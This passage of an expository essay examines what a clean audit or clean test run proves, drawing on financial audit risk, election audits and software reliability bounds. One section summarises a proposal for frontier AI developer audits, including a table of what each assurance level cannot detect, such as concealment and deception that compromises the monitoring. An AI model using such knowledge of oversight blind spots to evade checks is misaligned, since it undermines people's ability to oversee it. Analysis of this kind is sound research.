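Another defence of the product is that it is only a planning tool. Before an audit, nobody knows whether it will be clean, and pm is the share of all audits that will end with a material error missed. A firm needs that number to forecast how many of its clean opinions will turn out to be wrong. Leslie replied that auditors should plan with the same model they use to evaluate the evidence afterwards. A clean opinion is a claim about one company's accounts, given everything the auditors have found. He was right about what the opinion means, though for clients with low priors the distinction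 makes little practical difference.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, agreed with most of this but doubted that the worst cases would arise. Auditors who strongly expect an error probably would not run a test designed to accept the accounts. They would estimate the size of the error so that the company could adjust its figures, or have the company correct its records first.

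He also added false alarms to the calculation. If analytical review wrongly flags 5% of sound accounts and the detailed tests wrongly flag 10%, only 85.5% of sound accounts pass both. If the prior probability of an error is 25%, the probability of an error after a clean audit then rises from 0.99% to 1.16%. If the prior is 75%, it rises from 8.26% to 9.5%. These increases are probably too large for a finished audit, because auditors who wrongly suspect an error usually do more work and discover that the accounts are sound.

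Another of Kinney's corrections matters far more, although he worked it out only for the 25% prior, where its effect is small. Leslie's calculation excludes from the clean audits every case in which the company's own controls catch an error. But if staff correct the error, the accounts are sound by the time the auditors see them and will normally pass. Counting these accounts lowers the probability of an error from 0.99% to 0.80% at a prior of 25%, from 8.26% to 2.8% at 75%, and from 36.31% to 3.8% at 95%.

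Leslie's most alarming figures therefore depend on where the 3% comes from. If effective controls have already corrected most errors, the auditors begin with a much lower prior and the product is a fair approximation. If the controls do nothing and the auditors' own procedures achieve the whole 3%, his figures hold. Leslie counted controls that prevent errors as part of the prior. He contrasted a financial institution, whose billions of dollars in securities would soon vanish without vaults and guards, with a maker of concrete supports weighing at least two tons each, which would waste money on guard dogs. An auditor could reasonably give both a low prior for theft, but the institution's would depend on its controls continuing to work.

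Both men accepted that the inputs were uncertain. Kinney gave the example of an auditor who believes the controls miss 30% of errors when they actually miss 50%. In Leslie's calculation with a prior of 75%, correcting that figure alone raises the probability of an error after a clean audit from 8.26% to 13.0%. Kinney also worried that auditors used to the earlier formula may already have allowed for inherent risk when judging the controls, and would now count it twice.

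The probability of a material error after a clean result also depends on the size of the errors in sound accounts. Leslie's simple formula assumes that accounts contain either no error or one just large enough to be material. If the accounts are equally likely to be one dollar above the threshold or one dollar below it, auditors cannot tell the two apart from a sample, and a clean result leaves the probability of a material error at almost 50%. Leslie considered that case unrealistic. If the errors in sound accounts are instead spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the probability after a clean result is 8.3% rather than 2.9%. Sound accounts with small errors often fail a test that requires an error-free sample, so passing is weaker evidence that accounts are sound. Kinney doubted that this refinement would change sample sizes much, given how imprecise auditors' judgements are.

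### What auditing standards ask for

A decade later Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, made the same criticism of a standard called AUP24. He argued that the conditional probability was the more suitable measure, and that it is not necessarily correlated with the joint probability. For instance, a prior of 5% with a miss probability of 45% and a prior of 75% with a miss probability of 3% both give a joint probability of 2.25%, but the probability of an error after a clean result is 2.3% in the first case and 8.26% in the second. Like Kinney, Johnstone also wanted the calculation to include false alarms.

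US standards for listed companies no longer rely on an explicit multiplication. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets these standards, defines audit risk in *AS 1101* (2010) as "a function of the risk of material misstatement and detection risk". Older wording that the PCAOB has replaced referred to the risk of these events "occurring jointly". The current standard gives no formula for the probability of an error after a clean audit, but it requires auditors to accept less detection risk where misstatement is more likely.

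That rule is directionally correct under either measure, but the allowable miss rates differ greatly. If the prior probability of an error is 95%, auditors could miss up to 3.2% of errors and still keep the joint probability of an error and a clean audit at 3%. To keep the probability of an error after a clean audit at 3%, they could miss only 0.16%.

According to *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025), the International Standards on Auditing also let auditors choose how to quantify sampling risk, as long as they reduce it to an acceptably low level. Auditors may therefore use Bayesian methods, though few do. Derks and colleagues think more should, because the standards call for evidence that can support a company's claims as well as contradict them. In their example, an auditor checks 99 purchase orders for incorrect signatures and finds none. The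 conventional test of the claim that at most 3% are incorrect gives a p-value of 1, so the auditor has no evidence against the claim but has not measured the evidence for it.

Larger samples do not remove every source of error. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, warns that auditors can examine every item and still miss a material misstatement. If a company has left some debts out of its books, checking all the recorded debts will not reveal them. Auditors have to sample from somewhere the omitted debts would appear, such as later payments. They may also examine a false document without noticing that it is false.

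### Election audits

Election auditors have an easier problem, and can set the miss probability in advance. In many elections, scanners count paper ballots, and the auditors need to rule out a count that produced the wrong winner. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) describes the *risk-limiting audit*, which Philip Stark proposed for this purpose. Officials keep a list of where every ballot is stored, draw ballots at random and read them by hand. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, they stop. Otherwise they draw more, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand and correct the result if necessary.

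The *risk limit* is the highest probability, often 5%, that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that person did not win. It is an upper limit on m. There are no false alarms, because officials must complete a full hand count before they can overturn a result.

One method, BRAVO, shows how the ceiling works. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) describes it for a contest with two candidates and no invalid votes. Suppose the auditors compare a tie with a 55% share for the reported winner. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 / 0.5) for each sampled vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 (0.45 / 0.5) for each vote for the other candidate. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when the score exceeds 20 (1 / 0.05). A sample of 600 ballots with 330 for the reported winner gives 20.2, just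 enough to stop. If officials return each ballot to the pool before drawing the next, the calculation is the same for a town as for a country.

If the contest was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the reported winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. The auditors don't need to know how the miscount happened or how likely it was.

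This guarantee depends on features of elections that company accounts lack. The list covers every ballot, and a hand reading of the ballots is by definition the correct result. Auditors also know that the hardest wrong outcome to detect is a tie, because it is the closest to a win.

The sample must also be unpredictable, because someone who knew which ballots the auditors would read could falsify the electronic records of the others. Rivest therefore recommends generating the random numbers only after officials have published the results, for instance by rolling dice in public. Losing candidates may ask auditors to check particular ballots, but these cannot count towards the random sample. The guarantee covers only the counting. If someone replaced paper ballots before the audit, or voters failed to notice that a machine had printed the wrong choice, the audit would confirm whatever the paper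 showed.

### Risk limits and the probability of a wrong winner

A risk limit of 5% means that if a reported result is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing the error. The share of confirmed winners who are wrong can be higher or lower. If one reported result in a thousand is wrong and the audit misses 5% of those, the probability that a confirmed winner is wrong is 0.005%. That probability rises to 4.8% if half of reported results are wrong, and to 31% if nine in ten are. The risk limit is useful because it holds however often reported results are wrong, but for the same reason voters cannot use it alone to work out how likely it is that the wrong person has taken office.

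A Bayesian audit, which Rivest and Emily Shen introduced in 2012, directly calculates the probability that the reported winner is wrong. The auditors start with a prior over the possible vote shares, update it as they read ballots, and stop when this probability falls below a chosen limit. Huang and colleagues call it the upset probability and stress that it is not the risk.

A very small sample can show the difference. Suppose auditors consider every vote share equally likely beforehand, look at one ballot at a time and stop once the upset probability is below 5%. If the first four ballots are all for the reported winner, the upset probability is 3.1% and they stop. But if the contest was a tie, the first four ballots would all be for the reported winner 6.25% of the time. The chance of confirming a false winner is therefore already above 5%, and later ballots would add to it. A real audit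 would begin with a larger sample (Rivest suggests at least 20 ballots for two candidates), but the two limits would still differ.

Huang and colleagues show that setting a stricter threshold for the upset probability also makes a Bayesian audit risk-limiting. With a prior that puts half its weight on an exact tie and the rest on a genuine win, a threshold of 4.76% guarantees a risk limit of 5%.

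Rivest sees value in both approaches and likes Bayesian audits partly because they work with any voting system, including those in which voters rank the candidates. Election officials have mostly adopted risk-limiting audits. Colorado completed the first statewide one in 2017, and by 2020 officials had run pilots in more than 50 elections in 14 US states and Denmark. Risk-limiting audits seem the better choice for a public dispute because supporters of the losing candidate don't have to accept anybody's prior.

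### When the audited firm chooses its conduct

Publishing election results before drawing the audit sample prevents a cheat from adapting to the audit. Companies usually can adapt, so the prior probability that their accounts are misstated depends on the audits they expect. Kinney made a similar point about gun checks at Kansas City's airport. A security worker there could not say how many passengers would carry guns without the checks, because passengers know about the checks and act accordingly. Multiplying separate estimates of inherent risk and control risk may therefore be wrong.

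In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, some firms always comply with a regulation, while others decide in each period whether to violate it. An audit may not take place, and one that does catches a violation only some of the time. Suppose an undetected violation earns a firm 1, a detected one costs it 4, and an audit catches half of all violations. A firm that ignores the future then expects to gain from a violation whenever it thinks the chance of an audit is below 40%. In the full model, a firm has more to lose, because a detected violation also ends its relationship with the regulator.

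How much a clean audit shows depends on how often strategic firms break the rules. Suppose 100 firms are audited, of which 50 always comply and 50 are strategic. If all the strategic firms violate and 25 of them pass, a firm with a clean audit still has a one in three chance of having broken the rules. The probability that it always complies rises from 50% to 67%. If the strategic firms violate only 10% of the time because they expect frequent audits, the chance of a violation after a clean audit is just 2.6%. But the probability that the firm always complies rises only to 51%, because nearly all the strategic firms pass too. Most of the reassurance in this second case comes from deterrence, and would disappear if firms came to expect fewer audits.

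A clean audit also affects a firm's later conduct, because it shows the firm that the inspector can carry out audits and makes another one seem more likely. After a long run of missed audits, strategic firms conclude that the inspector probably cannot audit them. Under the paper's conditions, they all eventually violate, even if a capable inspector is trying as hard as possible. A clean audit from several years ago may therefore be weak evidence about a firm that nobody has inspected since.

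These results come from theory rather than data, and the model makes the auditor's job easier by assuming that firms cannot hide evidence to reduce an audit's chance of catching a violation.

### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and concealment is a central concern. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and lists what an audit at each level could not detect.

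| Level | Main basis for the conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that only sophisticated testing would bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Direct evidence gathered over months from parts of the company | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
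| AAL-3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought prompt investment might make both possible during 2027.

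The last column of the table describes blind spots without giving their size. Suppose there is a 7% chance that a company has an unconcealed safety problem and a 3% chance that it has one it is hiding. If an AAL-1 audit catches 80% of unconcealed problems and no hidden ones, a clean result would lower the total chance of a problem from 10% to 4.7%. Hidden problems would account for 3.2 percentage points of that. Someone who already distrusted the company would start with a higher estimate for hidden problems, so the same audit would reassure them less.

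Brundage and colleagues describe an AAL-3 conclusion as "highly likely to be true", but how likely it is to be true also depends on how likely a problem was before the audit. They recognise that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, since a company can alter its systems within days of an audit.

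Some of the proposals by Brundage and colleagues would bring AI audits closer to election audits. One is to keep an account of all the computing power a company uses, so that a large training run could not go unrecorded. This account would serve part of the purpose that the list of ballots serves in an election audit, because auditors cannot sample from training runs they don't know exist. Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

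## What a run of tests without failure says about hidden defects

A review can also consist of trying the product. Testers might feed a program thousands of inputs, or doctors might give a drug to hundreds of volunteers, without seeing a failure. This is evidence that the failure rate, θ, is low, but it is usually much weaker evidence that the product has no defects.

### The rule of three

If each test fails with probability θ and the tests are independent, a product gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^n. The classical method finds the failure rate at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

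(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = −2.996. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This approximation is known as the *rule of three*. If 600 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper limit on the rate of strokes is 1 in 200.

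*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assembling medical evidence, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. At 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says the rule was first discussed in medical literature in 1975 and also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 600 patients were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 20. Regulators want companies to use the rule when doctors first report a side effect after a drug has gone on sale. This can make a very rare effect look common, because the limit depends only on how many patients were in the trials.

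The 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests that a level other than 95% may be useful in small, early trials, where 95% may not be the right standard.

Safety engineers often want 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. If it handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, its testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

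A claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests. The original safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England required its main software protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 tests without failure. Bishop and colleagues recall that experts could not agree that the evidence justified it. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on other grounds, including the quality of the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing supported the weaker figure only after they had licensed the reactor.

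Some systems need to be more reliable than any practical amount of testing can show. Showing with 99% confidence that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest.

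### What the limit takes for granted

The tests have to resemble real use. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes operational testing, in which test cases have the same statistical properties as the demands the software will meet in service. Suppose that a program always fails in one situation, which makes up 1 in 100 real demands but only 1 in 5,000 test cases. The program has a 40% chance of passing all of 4,602 tests, and its testers would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100.

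The limit on the failure rate also assumes that every failure is noticed. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) points out that a person can examine the results of a few tests, but thousands or millions of tests need an automatic checker. Such a checker can usually confirm only that the output meets some necessary conditions, so it will pass some wrong answers. If it detects half of all failures, the limit doubles, and 4,602 clean tests support only a failure rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it can't detect some kind of failure, no number of clean tests puts an upper limit on how often that kind happens.

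Drug trials have the same problem. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The formula (1 − θ)^n assumes the tests are independent, so that passing one does not make a product with a given failure rate any more likely to pass the next. Running the same test 4,602 times on a program that always responds to it the same way would provide no more evidence than running it once.

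### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

Some researchers have used clean tests to argue that a program has no faults. Suppose they know that any fault would make the program fail at least a certain share of tests. They can then calculate the highest probability that a faulty program would pass every test. If that probability is 5%, they claim 95% confidence that the program has no faults and so will never fail.

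Bertolino and Strigini show why this confidence is not the probability that the program is perfect. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, all 200 pass the tests, but so do 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones (5%). A program that has passed is therefore perfect with probability 200/690, or 29%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the prior probability p that a program is faulty is 98%, the probability m that the tests miss a faulty program is 5%, and the probability r that a program is faulty even though it passed is 71%.

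The confidence level in this argument is the coverage of the tests, 1 − m, and doesn't depend on how many programs were perfect to begin with. If 5,000 of the 10,000 had been perfect, 250 faulty programs would have passed, and a program that passed would have a 95.2% chance of being perfect. Anyone who reads a high confidence level as the probability that a program is perfect is in effect assuming that it had an even chance of being perfect before the tests. Bertolino and Strigini think a lower prior is reasonable for the vast majority of software.

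They also imagine testing two programs, one written by "notorious incompetents" and the other by the best company in the field. After both pass the same few tests, they have the same confidence level, but nobody would trust them equally. Suppose that 1% of the incompetents' programs and 60% of the company's are perfect, and that 5% of faulty programs from either source pass the tests. A program that passes then has a 17% chance of being perfect if the incompetents wrote it and a 97% chance if the company did.

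Incompetent suppliers may make more obvious mistakes, so their faulty programs should be less likely to pass. If only 0.1% of those faulty programs passed, the probability that a passing program from such a supplier is perfect would rise to 91%. That is a good reason to estimate m separately for each supplier, but the confidence level still can't be read as the probability that a program is perfect.

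### Testability

Bertolino and Strigini calculate m from a program's *testability*, t, the probability that one test exposes a fault if the program has any. It depends on the inputs the testers choose and on the checker as well as on the program. A faulty program passes n independent tests with probability

m = (1 − t)^n

Putting this into Bayes' rule, with no false alarms, gives the probability that a program has no fault after n clean tests:

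1 − r = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − t)^n)

Suppose a program has a 10% chance of being perfect before testing and, if it is faulty, a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each test. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that it is perfect rises only to 10.9%, because a faulty program would pass all 1,000 tests 90.5% of the time. Raising the probability to 50% would take about 22,000 clean tests, and raising it to 90% would take about 44,000. If a faulty program had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each test, 1,000 clean tests would raise the probability to 99.96%.

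Testers who want to know whether a program has any fault need not imitate real use. They can choose the inputs most likely to expose one, and they can have the checker watch the program's internal workings as well as its output, since a fault may corrupt a stored value without spoiling the answer. Both raise t and make a clean run more informative. (Making the program itself more fragile also raises t, but then any fault that survives will cause more failures.)

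The difficulty is measuring t. Bertolino and Strigini say that nobody has a trustworthy way to do this for software that needs to be extremely reliable. Such software has so few known faults that testers can hardly imagine what the unknown ones would be like.

A single average value of t can also be badly misleading. Suppose that a faulty program is equally likely to have an obvious fault, which one test in 100 exposes, or a subtle one, which one test in a million exposes. The average testability is about 1 in 200. Putting that into the formula gives m = 0.7% after 1,000 tests, and with a 10% prior of perfection, a clean run would raise the probability of perfection to 94%. But the subtle fault acts much like a shared blind spot, because a program that has it almost always passes. The correct value of m is therefore 50%, and the correct probability of perfection is 18%.

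Testers tend to find the obvious faults first, and the faults that remain after debugging are harder to expose. Given the same prior, a clean run at the end of a long debugging campaign is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of clean tests at the start. Bertolino and Strigini say that sensible testers switch to other kinds of input as debugging proceeds, to keep t high for the faults most likely to remain.

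### Conservative Bayesian inference

Applying Bayes' rule to a failure rate requires a prior distribution over every possible value from 0 to 1, which experts struggle to supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Muhammad use, experts state only the parts of the prior they can defend, and the assessor calculates with the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, and says nothing more about its failure rate. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with that belief assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% to certain failure. The chance that the system fails on its next demand is then 1.05%, almost all of it from the expert's 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider the method too pessimistic to be useful without test results.

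A few tests greatly reduce the worst-case risk. After 50 clean demands, we know the system does not fail every time, so the worst case now puts the 1% of doubt on a failure rate of about 2%. A system with that rate has a fair chance of passing 50 tests and could still do harm afterwards. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,700. More clean tests can't bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the expert never said that the failure rate might be lower than that.

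Clean tests are less reassuring when the expert's statements about the failure rate are weaker. The figure of 4,602 demands also follows from a uniform prior, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a 99% chance that the system will handle its next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad (November 2025) kept only three probabilities from the uniform prior, those of the failure rate being below one in a million, between that and a second value, and above the second value. They found that, under the least favorable prior consistent with those probabilities, the same assurance about the next 46 demands would require between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on the second value, or roughly ten times as many.

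In the case that needs the most tests, the worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that rate would almost certainly fail during 47,000 demands. But the uniform prior gives so little probability to much lower rates that 1 in 4,200 remains the most likely explanation of a clean run. As an expert adds more detail to the prior, the worst case moves towards the answer the full prior would give.

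Salako and Muhammad also consider clean runs that follow a failure and a repair. Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. With the failure kept in the record and a uniform prior, a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands requires 9,229 demands in total, including the failure. If the failure came on demand 4,602, restarting the count would take another 4,602 clean demands, while keeping the failure in the record would take 4,627. Under the worst consistent priors, one failure raises the total to between about 52,000 and 63,000.

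### Perfect, or only very reliable?

Engineers sometimes need the probability that a system is perfect. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) gives one reason, which is that a limit on the failure rate becomes less useful as a system's working life gets longer. A 99% chance of no failure in 100 demands requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the same chance over 10,000 demands requires about 1 in a million. A 99% probability of perfection is enough for any number of demands.

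The other reason concerns safety systems with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant. If the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect, engineers can get an upper limit on the system's failure rate by multiplying the first channel's failure rate by the probability that the second is imperfect. If those values are 1 in 1,000 and 1%, for example, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. This assumes that, once the two values are known, whether the first channel fails on a demand is independent of whether the second is imperfect. Engineers can't just multiply the two channels' failure rates, because separately built channels, like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, may fail together.

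Under conservative inference, clean tests may add little confidence that a system is perfect. Suppose an expert thinks a system has a 50% chance of being perfect, a 49% chance of failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands and a 1% chance of being worse. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs puts the 49% at a failure rate just above zero. Tests can't distinguish such a system from a perfect one, so even an unlimited number of clean tests raises the probability of perfection only from 50% to 50.5%.

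Bishop and colleagues had earlier reported that enough clean tests could make an expert almost certain that a system was perfect, however doubtful the expert was at first. They used the prior that is worst for predicting the next failure, and under that prior imperfect systems fail often enough for tests to expose them. Their result contradicts Zhao and colleagues' because the two groups chose different worst cases, and Zhao and colleagues' choice is the right one for a claim about perfection.

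The expert may have further beliefs that rule out the most extreme priors. Zhao and colleagues calculated the lowest probability of perfection after clean tests under several such restrictions, starting from 50% in each case:

| What the expert says about an imperfect system's failure rate | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
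| It follows a smooth curve from the beta family | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| The curve also has only one peak | 55.7% | 78.1% | 96.4% |
| It is at least 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

In the first three rows, the expert gives a 1% chance to failure rates above 1 in 1,000. In the last row, the expert has ruled out every failure rate between zero and 1 in 1,000, which Zhao and colleagues think unreasonable. They prefer the third row, because few people would believe that an imperfect system is likely to be either almost perfect or almost useless. They found that row's values by numerical search and have not proved that those values are the worst possible. They also insist that experts decide on such restrictions before seeing the test results, because experts who had seen them could keep ruling out priors until they got the answer they wanted.

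After 100,000 clean tests, the probability of perfection could be 50.5% or 96.4%, depending on the shape of a curve that nobody has observed. This matters less to users than it seems to, because they will probably never find out that a system is imperfect if it fails once in a trillion demands. The low figures show that testing is a poor way to establish perfection, but the remaining risk may still be very small.

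### When the tests may not be independent

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. Its model has two parameters: the product's failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. The tests are independent if the two are equal. If the second is higher, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes.

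In the extreme case, a product either passes every test or fails every test. If its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing the first test and the same chance of passing a million. A long clean run is then no better evidence than a single pass.

Salako and Zhao consider assessors who want the failure rate to be below 1 in 10,000 and think there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. One of these assessors starts out 63% confident that the product meets the target. By their formula, this assessor's worst-case confidence rises to about 83% after some 22,000 clean tests, then falls to 64% after 100,000 tests and 17% after a million. An assessor with the same prior who was sure the results were independent would be 99.998% confident after 100,000 clean tests.

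The fall in confidence follows from Bayes' rule. The assessor's prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. If the tests are independent, any product that can fail becomes less likely to have passed them all as the run gets longer. This doesn't happen with a product that misses the target but always gives the same result, so it gradually becomes the better explanation. In practice, the tests might be too easy or the checker might not detect failures, so a suspiciously long clean run is a good reason to examine the testing equipment.

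The result is also very pessimistic, because it puts the whole 5% of doubt on perfect correlation, when a real assessor would probably consider mild correlation more likely. Doubts about negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, have no noticeable effect. Salako and Zhao add that preliminary results look much better if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. If that chance were 10% and the chance of a bad, perfectly correlated product were 5%, only those two possibilities would remain after an endless clean run, and confidence would settle at 67%.

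### How many tests it takes to overrule the prior

If t is the chance that a test reveals a fault when one exists, each clean test multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − t. Two assessors who agree about t and see the same results will therefore always differ by the same factor as they did at the start. If that factor is ten, the more sceptical one needs about 2.3/t further clean tests to reach the other's present level of confidence. That is 230 tests if t is 1 in 100, and 23,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

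The incompetents' program has a 1% prior probability of perfection and the best company's has 60%, so their odds of containing a fault differ by a factor of about 150. If t is 1 in 100 for both programs, the incompetents' program must pass about 500 tests without failure to match the odds that the company's program has before any testing. If t is one in a million, it must pass about 5 million. Few testers could run that many, and Zhao and colleagues warn that in extremely long test campaigns, doubts about whether the tests are realistic and the checker is correct may outweigh everything else.

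## How often a surviving defect could cause failure

A defect that remains after a long run of clean tests probably causes failures rarely. A defect that makes a program fail once in every 100 hours, on average, has a 0.005% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 hours of realistic testing, while one that causes a failure once in every 100,000 hours has a 99% chance.

Rare failures can still do great harm, and testing does not show how much. A failure that is rare for one user may be frequent across a million users. Testing can also miss a defect by chance, since one that causes an average of four failures per test period has a 1.8% chance of causing none in a given period.

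### The worst case for one possible defect

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed how to limit the failure rate that testing leaves behind without knowing how often any particular defect causes failures. Let λ be the number of failures per hour that a defect would cause. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, the defect survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−λT). A defect that survives adds λ to the product's failure rate, while one that testers find and remove adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

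λe^(−λT)

A defect's expected contribution, λe^(−λT), is small when λ is high, because testers will almost certainly find the defect, and small when λ is low, because the defect rarely causes a failure. Setting the derivative, (1 − λT)e^(−λT), to zero shows that the contribution peaks at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). After 1,000 hours of testing, the worst defect is one that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average, and its expected contribution is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour. A defect that causes failures ten times as often would contribute 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, and one that causes them a hundredth as often would contribute 9.9 × 10⁻⁶.

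If p is the probability that the product contained the defect at the start, the limit becomes p/(eT). With p at 10% and T at 1,000 hours, this is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or one failure in 27,000 hours. For a product with N defects the limit is N/(eT), so an engineer who can estimate N can forecast the worst-case failure rate before testing starts.

The forecast assumes that testers notice every failure and immediately remove its cause without creating a new defect. If they need d failures to track down each cause, the limit is d times higher.

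Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the limit is not wildly pessimistic. A program would reach it only if all its defects caused failures equally often. If the defects' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is at most 4.2 times too high. They checked it against an experiment called PODS, in which three programs had 31 distinct defects between them. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. But the prediction used the number of defects that testers had found, which an assessor would not know in advance.

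### After a clean run

The limit p/(eT) averages over products whose defect survived testing and products whose defect testers removed, so it is not conditional on passing. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) explains that a defect with the worst failure rate, 1/T, survives in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, the failure rate after testing is zero. An assessor whose product has passed 1,000 hours without a failure knows that testers did not remove a defect, so the cases in which they did no longer belong in the average.

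Bayes' rule gives the expected failure rate after a clean run:

pλe^(−λT) / (1 − p + pe^(−λT))

The worst value of λ is now slightly different, and the limit is higher. For T = 1,000 hours, the two limits are:

| Prior probability of a defect | Averaged over all outcomes | Given a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ an hour |
| 50% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
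| 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | No limit |

The simpler formula is a good approximation when the prior is low. In the last row, a defect is certainly present, so a clean run means that it survived, and the expected failure rate is λ, however high λ is. In the other rows, a clean run is reassuring because the product may have no defect.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) derives the worst-case chance that a system will survive a given number of future uses, given that it has not failed so far. In one example, a safety system in a car model has a 50% chance of being free of faults, and the whole fleet runs for a year without a failure. The chance of another year without a failure is then at least 82.8%. Bishop and Bloomfield's unconditional formula gives 87.5%, which is too optimistic for an assessor who knows that the first year was free of failures.

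Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that an assumption that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor gives software a 50% chance of being faulty and assumes that, if it is faulty, it is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1. Before testing, faulty software would then be expected to fail on half of all demands. But such software would be very unlikely to pass many tests, so 1,000 demands without a failure would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 0.1%.

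### When use differs from testing

All these limits assume that the product meets the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that the original theory can't predict the limit just after a major change in that mix. In field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch, reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the move from field trials to full service may have caused the drop.

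His method for adjusting the limit assumes that a fault is equally likely to be in any line of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that line runs. For each stretch of code, the assessor divides how often it runs in use by how often it ran in testing. The assessor then averages these ratios, weighted by the length of each stretch, and multiplies the limit by that average.

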